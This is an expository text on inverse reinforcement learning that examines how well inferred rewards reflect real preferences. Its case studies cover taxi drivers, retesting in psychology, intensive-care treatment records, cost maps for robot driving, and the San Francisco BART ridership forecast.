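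A group's average can stay stable over time even when individual estimates are less stable. The laboratory study *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* found that the average fitted attitude to risk did not change over four visits, either among 28 healthy people or among 47 with depression. But individuals' estimates from one visit to another had a correlation of only 0.57 for the healthy people and 0.54 for those with depression. Showing that individual taxi drivers were stable would require correlating each driver's July weights with their December weights.

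It is also unclear whether the improving drivers' tastes changed. One of them, whom the researchers call John, raised his earnings from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour. His inferred preference for being near the train station became stronger, and the share of his trips that began there rose from 11.9% to 14.2%. A simpler explanation than a change in taste is that he had always wanted to earn money and had learned that the station was a good place to do it, though he may have come to like the station more. Income is not among the ten features, so a driver who wanted income as much as before but knew the city better would appear to have new preferences. Pan and colleagues attribute the shifts to drivers learning where to find passengers, light traffic and long trips.

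Selecting drivers who improved adds to the difficulty, because the method requires a settled policy and these drivers are the least likely to have had one. Choosing the 200 largest increases also tends to pick drivers who happened to have a bad July or a good December, and some of their weights may have shifted for the same reasons.

### How learning can look like a change of taste

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem mathematically, without human data. They point out that earlier work on modelling human errors assumed a policy that stays the same over time. In one of their models, the person estimates what each action is worth, chooses by applying the softmax rule to those estimates, and improves them with experience. For example, someone might try several genres of film before learning that she likes thrillers.

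The observer may then misjudge the person's current estimate because he has seen too few choices, and her estimate may itself be wrong. Observing more choices from the same period reduces only the first error.

Suppose the highway is really worth 1 more than the other road to the driver at the junction, but at first she thinks the two are equally good. Over three months, her estimate of the difference rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, and she takes the highway on 50%, 62% and 73% of mornings. An analyst who fits each month separately, as if her policy were fixed, will report that she gradually came to prefer the highway, even though what she wants never changed. If he combines the three months, he will infer a constant preference of about 0.48, less than half the true figure.

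A long enough record solves the problem if her estimates converge on the truth quickly enough. For example, if the sum of her errors over T choices never exceeds √T, her average error is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. Under conditions of this kind, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward from the overall frequencies of her choices. The proof assumes that she eventually learns the truth, but a driver who never tries the side road may remain wrong about it for years.

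Their second model makes a weaker assumption, that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. In that case no method is guaranteed to learn more than which action is best. The proof uses a person who chooses the same action every time. She may value only that action, or she may value all the actions equally, and her choices do not reveal which, even though they are perfectly stable.

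### Retesting people in the laboratory

Psychologists have measured stability more carefully, using the small choice models for which parameter recovery is routine. They usually report an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means everyone's score stayed the same relative to the others, and 0 means a person's first score does not help predict their second.

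Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, had 69 people learn which of two pictures paid better, then repeat the task five weeks later. To see how much of the instability came from limited data, they ran the same analysis on simulated people whose parameters never changed. With the fitting method that also uses information about the whole group, the reliabilities in one of the best-fitting models were:

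| Parameter | Real people | Simulated people who never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of choice | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Learning rate after gains | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Learning rate after losses | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The small amount of data explains why the simulated scores are below 1, but not why the real scores are so much lower. Either the participants changed or they did not behave as the model assumes. Personality questionnaires given to the same people had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.93.

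Other studies found higher figures. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reported reliabilities of 0.52 for sensitivity to reward and 0.45 for sensitivity to punishment in 47 people. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people and retested 115 of them after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43 when they fitted each session separately and 0.64 when they fitted both sessions together and estimated the correlation between them as part of the model. Both figures come from the same data, so the apparent stability depends partly on how the models are fitted.

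Pike and colleagues also found that parameters with similar meanings mostly did not agree across tasks. The strongest relationship, between two measures of how closely choices follow value, was only 0.35 when estimated within the model. A parameter can therefore be easy to recover and fairly stable over two weeks without describing how the person behaves in other tasks. The pattern extends to attitudes to risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 respondents and estimated a reliability of 0.25 for choice tasks, compared with 0.61 for people's own descriptions of how willing they are to take risks.

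A parameter can be highly reliable and still change over time. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, tested 90 people every week for 12 weeks. In one task, players learned when to press a key and when to hold back. The parameter for how large rewards and punishments seemed to a player rose with practice, but the players' ranking on it stayed nearly the same, and its reliability was 0.99.

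In a similar task, *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* found that sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled in the three days after the first session, then levelled off. People probably did not come to value the points three times as much that quickly. The parameter multiplies the rewards before the softmax rule turns them into choices, so it also rises when people understand the task better and choose more consistently. The June driver's doubled weights could have the same explanation.

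These figures show that researchers cannot assume stability even in simple tasks with well-understood models. They do not predict how stable the taxi drivers' weights are, because none of the tasks involved driving or flying, and a taxi produces far more data than an hour of picture choices.

### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

Suppose the driver would accept five extra minutes to save a dollar in January and twelve in June, and estimates from random halves of each month's data agree closely. Then no single inferred ratio can describe both months, which rules out the January figure as her fixed valuation of time. Her tastes may have changed, but she may instead have learned more about the traffic, or a feature missing from the model, such as a deadline at work, may have affected only one of the months. If the fitting method doesn't determine which of several equivalent rewards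 to return, two fits may also differ only because it returned a different one each time.

Inferred rewards can also agree because they share an error. If cameras fine everyone who uses a bus lane, and the model has no feature for fines, every driver will appear to dislike that lane in every month. If most people wrongly believe that a side road is slow, they will appear to dislike it too. An analyst can also make the same mistake in every analysis. In the earlier example, the analyst who assumed the wrong discount factor, and so inferred a value of 3.09 instead of 10, would get about 3.09 from each half of the person's data, from each session, and from the data of similar people.

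Comparisons are more informative when they change the suspected cause. For example, comparing drivers before and after cameras stop working, or pilots trained under different manuals, would help to separate a rule from a preference. The map can also be a suspected cause, as it was when Google's rewards differed between regions. The pilot study changed the definition of an expert but kept the same route, 27 states and ten features, so it could not detect an error in any of them.

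## Intensive care doctors: experts reading the reward weights

Two fits that share an error will agree, but someone who knows the job may spot the error by reading the reward. A reward that looks right to such a person has face validity. Researchers have often relied on this test in intensive care, where hospitals keep detailed records of patients' vital signs and each change in treatment.

The weights matter in intensive care because software that recommends treatments needs a reward, and a small change to it can alter the advice. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used reinforcement learning without IRL to choose ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients. They found 17,182 policies that scored well, but 44% did worse when the researchers changed the balance between short-term goals, such as oxygen levels, and long-term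 ones, such as survival.

### Seven weights for a ventilator

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, is an early attempt to infer doctors' priorities from their records. It covers when doctors take a patient off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. Doctors may have to put the breathing tube back if they remove it too early, but leaving it in too long exposes the patient to other risks.

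The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Yu and colleagues kept 707 admissions of adults who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, received the sedative propofol and left hospital alive. They used 566 for fitting and 141 for testing, and filled the gaps between measurements to get one reading every ten minutes. The state had 13 features, including heart rate, oxygen settings, age and whether the patient was on the ventilator. Each of the eight actions combined ventilator on or off with one of four levels of propofol.

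The researchers took the reward's seven terms from an earlier design based on a Philadelphia hospital's guidelines. IRL supplied only the weights, which had to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

| Weight | When it applies | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH are in their normal ranges | 0.26 |
| C2 | One of these changes sharply (penalty) | 0.06 |
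| C3 | The patient comes off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | The patient stays off | 0.12 |
| C5 | The patient is off despite poor oxygen readings (penalty) | 0.08 |
| C6 | The patient stays on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C7 | The patient goes back on (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues switched to Bayesian IRL after a method that matches average feature counts failed to converge. They began by treating all sets of weights as equally plausible. The paper reports one final set, with no range of uncertainty.

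Yu and colleagues, who work in computer science departments, judged the weights themselves. They concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs in range and about time on the ventilator, and that this finding could help design new treatment protocols.

On the test patients, the policy based on the inferred weights chose the same combination of ventilator and sedative as the doctors 53.9% of the time. The figure was 53.5% for equal weights and between 14% and 24% for three random sets. The doctors' choices therefore barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones, although the two describe quite different priorities.

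For the ventilator alone, the match was 99.7%. But test admissions averaged about 1,065 ten-minute steps. If the ventilator went on or off three times during a stay of that length, a rule that always left it as it was would also score 99.7%.

The paper's abstract adds that doctors pay more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen readings. This claim rests mainly on how heavily the fitted policy relied on each of the 13 features, which is different from the reward. The policy relied most on age, which doctors can't be trying to change. The policy with equal weights ranked the features very similarly, so what IRL inferred explains little of the pattern. Even so, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite the study as having inferred clinicians' implicit trade-offs. They also note that such work recovers a single objective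 for care providers and omits patients' stated preferences.

### A large weight that may mean the opposite

The largest weight, C6, applies whenever a patient stays on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues call it a cost, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* that the earlier design penalised each extra hour of ventilation. The plus sign may therefore be a misprint.

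The match rates suggest instead that C6 is a bonus. In that case, the inferred weights make a step on the ventilator worth 0.16 more than a step off it, equal weights make the two worth the same, and all three random sets make a step off worth more. That would explain why the random sets matched the doctors' ventilator decisions only 35% to 46% of the time, provided that patients spent most of their stay on the ventilator. If C6 is a cost, all five sets make a step off worth more, the inferred weights by the largest margin, and the inferred weights' 99.7% match is hard to explain. This comparison ignores the penalties for poor oxygen readings, so it isn't conclusive.

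Neither reading of C6 makes good sense as a description of doctors. If C6 is a bonus, it would mean that doctors like keeping patients on ventilators, when it may only reflect that they usually did so. If it is a penalty, ten minutes of ventilation would be 14 times as bad as having to put a patient back on a ventilator, not counting the ventilator time that follows. An intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, would probably have objected to both readings.

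The sizes of the other weights are also misleading. C1 is about four times C2, but that ratio depends on how the researchers scaled the two terms. If a patient's heart rate leaves its normal range, the C1 term falls by about 1 and the reward falls by 0.26. If the heart rate jumps by 30% in ten minutes, the C2 term is only 0.1, because it counts only the change above 20%, and the reward falls by 0.006. If the researchers had measured the jump in percentage points, the same preference would have needed a C2 one hundredth the size.

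Blood pH may hardly count. The C1 formula changes gradually over a few units at each end of the normal range, which suits heart rate but not pH, where a change of half a unit can kill. If the researchers entered raw measurements, with a normal range of 7.3 to 7.5, a fall from a healthy 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 would change the term by only 0.002. A heart rate of 140 would change it about 500 times as much. A doctor who saw "stable vital signs: 0.26" would naturally assume that the figure covered all three.

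### One intensivist and five familiar measurements

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), showed their result to a doctor. They studied the treatment of dangerously low blood pressure (hypotension) in 16,502 patients from the same database. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. The researchers divided each treatment into five dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions.

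Intensivists had told the researchers that they tend to see a measurement as acceptable or concerning rather than as an exact number. The researchers therefore sorted five measurements into low, medium and high: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate (which builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble). The reward had a number for each of the 243 combinations. The method learned the cut-offs, and only about 73 combinations had a reward noticeably different from zero.

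A practising intensivist then looked at the cut-offs and rewards. High rewards went with higher blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed were the aims of treatment. The lower cut-off for blood pressure, about 47, was below what he expected, but he reasoned that doctors might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. Several other cut-offs differed from his own, and he suggested that the treatments weren't mainly aimed at those measurements. Some of the middling rewards weighted creatinine more heavily than blood pressure, which he found counterintuitive. The researchers suggested that an imperfect fit might explain this.

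Each explanation is reasonable, and one has some support, because the extreme rewards stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the fit, while the order of the middle ones varied. But every surprise in the review was explained in a way that did not count against the reward. The paper does not say what result would have counted as a failure, and it reports no attempt to hide from the doctor which reward the method had learned. He could have accepted a cut-off of 60 even more easily than the actual 47.

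The reward was also bound to reflect familiar concerns such as blood pressure and urine, because the researchers had chosen its five measurements in consultation with clinicians. It could not have shown whether a shortage of beds also influenced the doctors, although Yu and colleagues mention such shortages as one factor in intensive care decisions.

Making the reward readable also made it somewhat less accurate. It matched 64.4% of the doctors' actions, compared with 71.1% for a neural network that nobody could usefully read. Both started from a policy trained to copy the doctors, which matched 73.7%, so the match rates partly reflect copying.

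### Wrong signs behind an equal score

The best evidence for inspection comes from *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021). They fitted two kinds of reward to doctors' treatment of low blood pressure in 9,404 intensive care stays. Each reward was a sum of contributions from measurements, such as lactate and heart rate, predicted two hours ahead. Each contribution was a straight line in the linear reward and could be a curve in the flexible one. The linear and flexible rewards matched the doctors' actions 74.8% and 74.7% of the time, respectively.

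The two rewards differed greatly in ways the match rate did not show. The linear reward increased as systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell, as lactate rose and as the patient's coma deepened. Doctors treating low blood pressure aim for the opposite. The flexible reward had all three in the right direction and favoured an average blood pressure between about 65 and 100, the normal range.

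Chang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward's linear terms. Doctors want most measurements to stay in a middle range, which a linear term cannot express, and the fit seems to have compensated by changing the signs of the weights on correlated measurements. The poorly shaped collision feature in the German motorway example distorted a weight in a similar way.

When measurements are correlated, the inferred reward can put weight on the wrong one, even if every feature has the right shape. Suppose a doctor cares only about average blood pressure, with a weight of 2, and systolic pressure always rises and falls with it by the same amount in standard units. Weights of 2 on average pressure and 0 on systolic then predict exactly the same treatments as 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, though the last pair looks as if she wants to lower systolic pressure. Real measurements don't move together perfectly,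 so a large enough record could distinguish these weights, but in a smaller one the result may depend on chance.

In one of their simulations, Chang and colleagues knew the true reward, which was linear. The linear fit still got the direction of blood glucose wrong, but its policy scored 0.343 on the true reward, against 0.345 for the simulated expert. A reader who knew which way glucose should go would have caught this error, which the policy's performance did not reveal.

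For the real patients, the researchers compared the curves with published normal ranges and, for two measurements, with a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. Those standards existed before the fit, so this is closer to a test set in advance than the other clinical studies here. But the researchers made the comparison themselves, knew which curve came from their own method and judged it more leniently. The flexible reward also favoured a systolic pressure of around 200 and dangerously low blood oxygen, both of which they attributed to artefacts.

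Although the flexible reward looked right, its policy gave both treatments more often and at higher doses than the doctors did. The linear reward's policy gave fluids but no vasopressors, so comparing simulated with real treatment would also have exposed that reward's faults. The match rate did not reveal these problems because it depended heavily on copying the doctors' actions. When Chang and colleagues removed the part of the training that kept the policy close to those actions, the flexible reward's match rate fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

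### Information missing from the record

A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey or is struggling to breathe, and may never write it down. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in which doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the database omits blood pressure, a softmax fit gives B a reward 1.1 higher than A for everyone and treats a quarter of the decisions as mistakes, although every patient received the right treatment. An expert might still find that reward plausible, since B is the usual treatment.

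Their method first fits a standard reward to the record and freezes it. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to the reward in each hospital stay that would make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. They tested it on intensive care patients with low blood pressure, using a newer version of the Boston database:

| Information given to the method | Match with standard reward | Match with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
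|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and measurements of little predictive value | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The adjustments shrank when the researchers added useful measurements and hardly changed when they added weak ones, as they should if they reflect missing information. But the rise from 63% to 89% does not measure how much the doctors knew. Each stay has up to 120 adjustable numbers, and although the method penalises large ones, it sets them using the same treatments it is meant to explain. The match would therefore improve whether the doctors were responding to something at the bedside, had different habits or were making mistakes. Benac and colleagues openly assume that the doctors were right. The main text reports no review of the learned reward by clinicians.

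In an earlier study, *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) made nearly the opposite assumption. They inferred a reward from the records of patients with low blood pressure or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then discarded the half of the records that departed most from the consensus and fitted the reward again. If a doctor departed from the consensus because of something she saw at the bedside, this procedure treats her decision as a poor one and discards it. Patients whose records were discarded were not detectably more likely to have died in hospital, though death is a crude measure of the quality of care.

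Bovenzi and colleagues present it as a good sign that average measurements in the highest-reward states were generally closer to clinical norms after the pruning. For low blood pressure, however, the changes were tiny, and creatinine and two liver enzymes moved slightly away from normal. For sepsis, the average oxygen concentration patients breathed in those states rose from 97% to 100%, while ordinary air is 21% oxygen. Patients who need pure oxygen are usually very ill, so doctors are very unlikely to have been aiming for this. The value was the same in all of those states, which suggests a fault in the data. The paper reports no review by clinicians, who might have questioned it.

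Doctors' written notes may contain some of what the tables of vital signs leave out, though they also omit anything the doctors didn't write down. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses such notes to learn a reward for treating sepsis.

### Asking doctors before they see the answer

A fairer test would have each doctor write down, before the reward is fitted, which measurements should matter, in which direction, and how much of one she would trade for another. For example, she could say how many extra hours on a ventilator she would accept to avoid one reintubation. Stating these trade-offs in hours and events avoids the scaling problem. Doctors can put numbers on their priorities, as *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (2026) shows, although it did not test IRL. In that study, 22 psychiatrists and primary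 care doctors used sliders to weight the criteria for choosing an antidepressant.

Alternatively, doctors could try to pick the learned reward out from a set of decoys. The decoys have to be plausible, or anyone could reject them on sight. For the ventilator study, the equal weights would make a good decoy, since they matched the doctors' actions almost as well as the learned reward did. Another would be a reward fitted after the researchers shuffled the treatments among patients. If ten doctors each guessed among five rewards, two would pick the learned one on average, and the chance of six or more picking it would be only about 0.6%.

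None of the clinical IRL studies described here reports either kind of test, though others may. Passing either test would show that the reward resembles what doctors believe about their own aims, but those beliefs could be wrong.

A mismatch could be more informative, if researchers followed it up. Intensivists might say beforehand that creatinine should hardly matter, while the learned reward gives it a large weight. The researchers could then find held-out patients for whom the stated and learned weights predict different treatments, and check which treatments the doctors gave. If the learned weights predicted better, and also did so at a second hospital with different equipment and record-keeping, the large creatinine weight would deserve to be taken seriously. If they did no better than the stated weights, it was probably a fitting error.

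## Urban driving: engineers inspecting cost maps

A doctor can read a reward's seven weights and object to one of them, but a neural-network reward may contain half a million numbers, none of which stands for kerbs or grass. Robotics researchers therefore inspect the network's output. They feed it a scan of a street, colour each patch of ground by its cost, and check whether the resulting map makes sense.

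In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) applied this approach to a large set of real drives. Some robots still use the study's network design.

### A golf cart in Milton Keynes

Over a year, 13 people drove a modified electric golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England, covering more than 120 kilometres. Two lidars, which measure distance with lasers, scanned the surroundings. The researchers divided a 25-metre square of ground around the cart into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the network received the average height of the laser points, how much the heights varied, and whether any scan had reached the cell. The researchers cut the drives into more than 25,000 overlapping stretches, each 12 to 15 metres long.

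The network returns one cost per cell. Training uses the maximum entropy method, except that it compares how often the driver and the model visit each cell instead of comparing their feature totals. If the driver crossed a cell that the model crosses only 20% of the time, the cell's cost gets a downward correction of 0.8. If the driver avoided a cell that the model crosses 30% of the time, the cost gets an upward correction of 0.3. These corrections are passed back through the network, so the costs of similar-looking cells change too.

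The researchers compared three networks with a cost map that engineers had designed by hand. The engineers' rule marks a cell as an obstacle if the heights in it vary a lot, widens every obstacle to allow for the size of the cart, and treats unseen ground as impassable.

| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from driven path | Driven paths wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
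| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

Lower values are better in every column. The pooling network summarises each small neighbourhood and loses the exact position of objects. The multi-scale network has one branch that pools and one that doesn't.

The last column is a partial substitute for the true cost map, which nobody had. A path that someone drove is passable. The researchers added artificial paths that ran into obstacles, set each network's cost limit low enough to reject all of them, and counted how many driven paths that limit also rejected. No network accepted a collision path, but the researchers chose the limits to ensure this, so the result is little evidence of safety on other streets. The test also checks only whether the map separates passable ground from obstacles, not whether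 it captures which of two passable routes people prefer.

The pooling network predicted driving almost as well as the standard one, but at its safe limit it rejected every path people had driven. Its cost map also looked smoother than the standard network's, so the map's appearance would have been misleading too.

Drawing the maps was more useful when a sensor was misaligned. When one lidar was tilted by one degree, the hand-made map filled with obstacles that did not exist, a fault anyone could have seen at once by comparing the map with the street. That map rejected 97% of the driven paths, compared with 53% for the multi-scale network.

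### Stairs, slopes and underpasses

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, examined how the maps handled difficult places. The hand-made rule could mark a slope as an obstacle because the ground rises within a cell, or an underpass because the laser hits both floor and ceiling. It could also treat stairs as passable. A network trained only on the drives found the main obstacles, but its maps also contained noise and false obstacles.

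The researchers then trained a network to reproduce the hand-made map and refined the network with IRL. Its maps then had sharper edges around obstacles and correctly showed slopes as passable and stairs as impassable. The 2017 follow-up journal article, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, also reports that refining a hand-made map this way helps with stairs, slopes and underpasses.

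The prediction scores improved too, but unevenly. The extra training step reduced the distance from the driven path by about 17%, from 0.218 to 0.182, but the negative log-likelihood only from 47.5 to 46.8. The hand-made map scored 0.286 and 56.4. These figures come from shorter paths than those in the table. Neither score shows whether a map is wrong about stairs, because drivers go near them so rarely that a mistake there hardly affects an average over thousands of paths. Someone inspecting the maps can look directly at the stairs and spot a dangerous error in a single picture.

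However, Wulfmeier and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, using scenes they had chosen to show the weaknesses of the hand-made map. Their inspection again assesses face validity, with the same risk of lenient judgment as in intensive care. The extra training step also makes the inspection partly circular, because engineers are likely to approve of a map that began as a copy of an engineer's map.

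### Ground that nobody drove on

The correction to a cell's cost is the difference between the driver's visits to that cell and the model's. If neither visits it, the correction is zero, and the cell's cost comes from its resemblance to other ground or from the hand-made map. Its colour may therefore look reasonable even though no driver has provided evidence for it.

The training data can also make the maps show preferences that drivers don't have. All the learned maps showed obstacles starting about 13 metres from the cart, the length of the recorded paths. The model sometimes planned through cells beyond that distance, but no recorded path reached them, so training could only raise their cost. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw this as a useful way to limit how far the cart relies on its sensors. An inspector who saw the high cost on open ground would be wrong to conclude that drivers dislike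 it.

An inspector can also easily see the opposite error, a kerb marked as free, by laying the cost map over a camera image. Wrong trade-offs are much harder to spot. Suppose a path around a lawn crosses ten cells that cost 1 each, while a short cut crosses four cells of grass. The short cut costs less than the path if grass costs 2 per cell (8 against 10), but more if grass costs 3 (12 against 10). Both maps show grass as worse than the path, so an inspector could easily approve either.

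A cost map does not show every trade-off. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) uses the multi-scale network design for a small robot that travels through parks, shopping centres and residential streets. The robot chooses among 31 curved paths by combining the learned cost with the distance to its next goal. The researchers set the weight on distance by hand, at a tenth of the weight on the learned cost. This weight, which does not appear in the map, partly determines how far the robot will detour to avoid grass.

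Zhang and colleagues also found a way to learn about ground that people avoid. Where the robot's planned route differed from the human's, the system generated alternative routes and asked an operator to mark the unacceptable ones. Retraining on these answers cut human interventions by about 70%. On a 1.9-kilometre route, the robot needed one intervention, compared with 48 for the best rival method. However, the retrained reward reflects the operator's judgements as well as the demonstrators' behaviour.

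The researchers add that the cost maps were accurate even when the robot failed. They had no true map to compare them with, so they presumably mean the maps looked right. Even so, a map that looks right during a failure is a reason to check the planner or the goal before retraining the reward.

Recent off-road systems handle missing evidence more explicitly. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) learns from 1,130 kilometres of recorded tracks and treats ground without tracks as unlabelled rather than bad. A field without tracks may be impassable, or nobody may have needed to cross it.

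*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) gives each cell a range of possible costs with a probability for each. Suppose one cell is certain to cost 2.8, while another has an 80% chance of costing 1 and a 20% chance of costing 10. Both average 2.8, so an ordinary map would show them in the same colour. On a map of the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, the first cell stays at 2.8 and the second rises to 10. An inspector can compare the two maps to see where the network is unsure.

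The researchers tested this on an all-terrain vehicle on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. The training data contained no traffic cones, and the vehicle planned a path straight through them when it used average costs but went around them when it used the more cautious costs. It had two collisions on the course with average costs and none with cautious costs, too few to estimate a collision rate. Triest and colleagues call their treatment of uncertainty rudimentary.

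### A chessboard on an empty car park

An inspector can also reject a cost map that predicts behaviour perfectly. Suppose a vehicle in an empty car park can move only to one of the four neighbouring cells, and every cell costs 2 to enter. Now suppose the cells are coloured like a chessboard, and the cost rises to 3 for black cells and falls to 1 for white ones.

Every move takes the vehicle to a cell of the other colour, so a route between two white cells enters equal numbers of black and white cells. A four-move route still costs 8 and a six-move route still costs 12. If the vehicle starts on white and ends on black, every route enters one extra black cell and costs 1 more than before. In both cases, the costs of all routes between the same two cells change by the same amount, so preferences between those routes stay the same. This is potential shaping, with h equal to ½ on white cells and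 −½ on black ones.

The new map predicts exactly the same routes as the plain map, even though it looks absurd because it shows half of an empty car park at three times the cost of the rest. Its appearance is therefore not evidence against the prediction claim.

Diagonal moves break the equivalence because they stay on one colour. On the plain map, a diagonal move costs 2 and the two straight moves to the same cell cost 4. On the chessboard map, the straight moves still cost 4, but the diagonal costs 1 between white cells and 3 between black ones. Under the softmax choice rule, the odds of taking the diagonal over one particular pair of straight moves are about 7 to 1 on the plain map. On the chessboard map, they are about 20 to 1 on white and 2.7 to 1 on black. If each moment spent in a cell costs as much as entering it, waiting also distinguishes the two maps, because a driver with chessboard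 costs would prefer to wait on white.

Driving around a loop before continuing must cost the same on both maps, or the odds between the longer and shorter routes would change. The changes to the cells around any loop must therefore add up to zero. Going to a neighbouring cell and back is a loop of two moves, so neighbouring cells must have equal and opposite changes. On a four-neighbour grid, only a chessboard pattern meets this condition, though the amount added and subtracted can be any size. With diagonal moves, three cells can all be neighbours of one another, so all three changes must be zero. Waiting is a loop of one move, so the change to any cell where the car can wait must also be zero.

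Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this result for environments that have no chance events and let a person get from any situation to any other. In these environments, behaviour that follows the softmax rule determines the reward, up to an added constant, only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. Every loop on the four-neighbour grid has an even number of moves, so the condition fails. Adding a single loop of one or three moves is enough to remove the ambiguity. For inferring what a mouse wants from its path through a maze, Kim and colleagues recommend a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

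Their theorem is consistent with the ambiguity at the driver's junction because it assumes that the person makes a known and sufficiently large number of decisions, after which nothing else counts. The car park example instead assumes that costs belong to cells, not moves. If neither assumption held, diagonal moves and waiting would not be enough to identify the reward.

Zhang and colleagues' robot can move in eight directions during training, so its data could rule out a chessboard pattern. *Watch This* used only the shape of each path and ignored its timing, so the training data did not record pauses at crossings. Even when the theorem applies, it assumes that the analyst knows the exact probability of every choice. A few thousand short drives are not enough to determine those probabilities for ground that people almost never cross.

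### Simplifying and probing a reward

If many rewards predict the same behaviour, an engineer can choose one that is easy to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before drawing it. They found the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. In the car park example, such a method could look for the chessboard adjustment that makes neighbouring cells most alike, which would recover the plain map.

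The simpler map may be wrong. If the white cells were smoothly paved and the driver really preferred them, simplification would remove that preference, and engineers could not detect the mistake from a record of four-way moves. The error would matter once the vehicle could move diagonally, because the two maps would then predict different routes.

Engineers can also use saliency maps to investigate what a network responds to. These maps highlight the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used them on a network that was given pictures from before and after each move in a simple grid world. The learned reward depended mainly on the picture after the move, which suggested that the network was not calculating the reward as they had expected.

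They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and specially constructed inputs to test them, although the inputs take longer to make. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) gives a similar warning about saliency maps for networks that choose actions. Changing individual pixels can produce images unlike anything the network learned from, so its response to them may not explain its normal behaviour.

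An engineer could find the height at which the network begins to treat a kerb as an obstacle by taking a real lidar scan, raising a kerb in it one centimetre at a time and recording when the kerb's cost jumps. To check whether drivers do the same, she would still need recordings of them choosing whether to cross kerbs of about that height.

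## School subsidies in Mexico: predicting behaviour after a public policy change

The plain map and the chessboard map of the car park predict the same routes until the vehicle can move diagonally. A change in conditions can therefore distinguish between rewards that no amount of data from the old conditions could tell apart. An analyst can test a reward by fitting it under one set of conditions, using it to predict what people will do under another, and comparing the prediction with what they do. An accurate prediction supports the claim that the reward transfers, at least for changes like the one tested.

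The clearest examples with real people come from economists, who often fit such models to forecast the effects of public policies that nobody has tried. Most of these forecasts are hard to check. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market which forecasts that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution. Nobody can test this forecast unless Denmark makes those tax changes.

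### A railway that commuters had not yet used

In a 2002 account in ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden describes an early forecast that he could check. His team surveyed commuters around San Francisco in 1972 and 1973 and predicted how they would travel to work once BART, the region's new rapid transit system, was running. In 1975 the team interviewed the same people again.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
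|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Car pool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. ACCESS Magazine also reports that BART itself had expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the 131,400 who rode.

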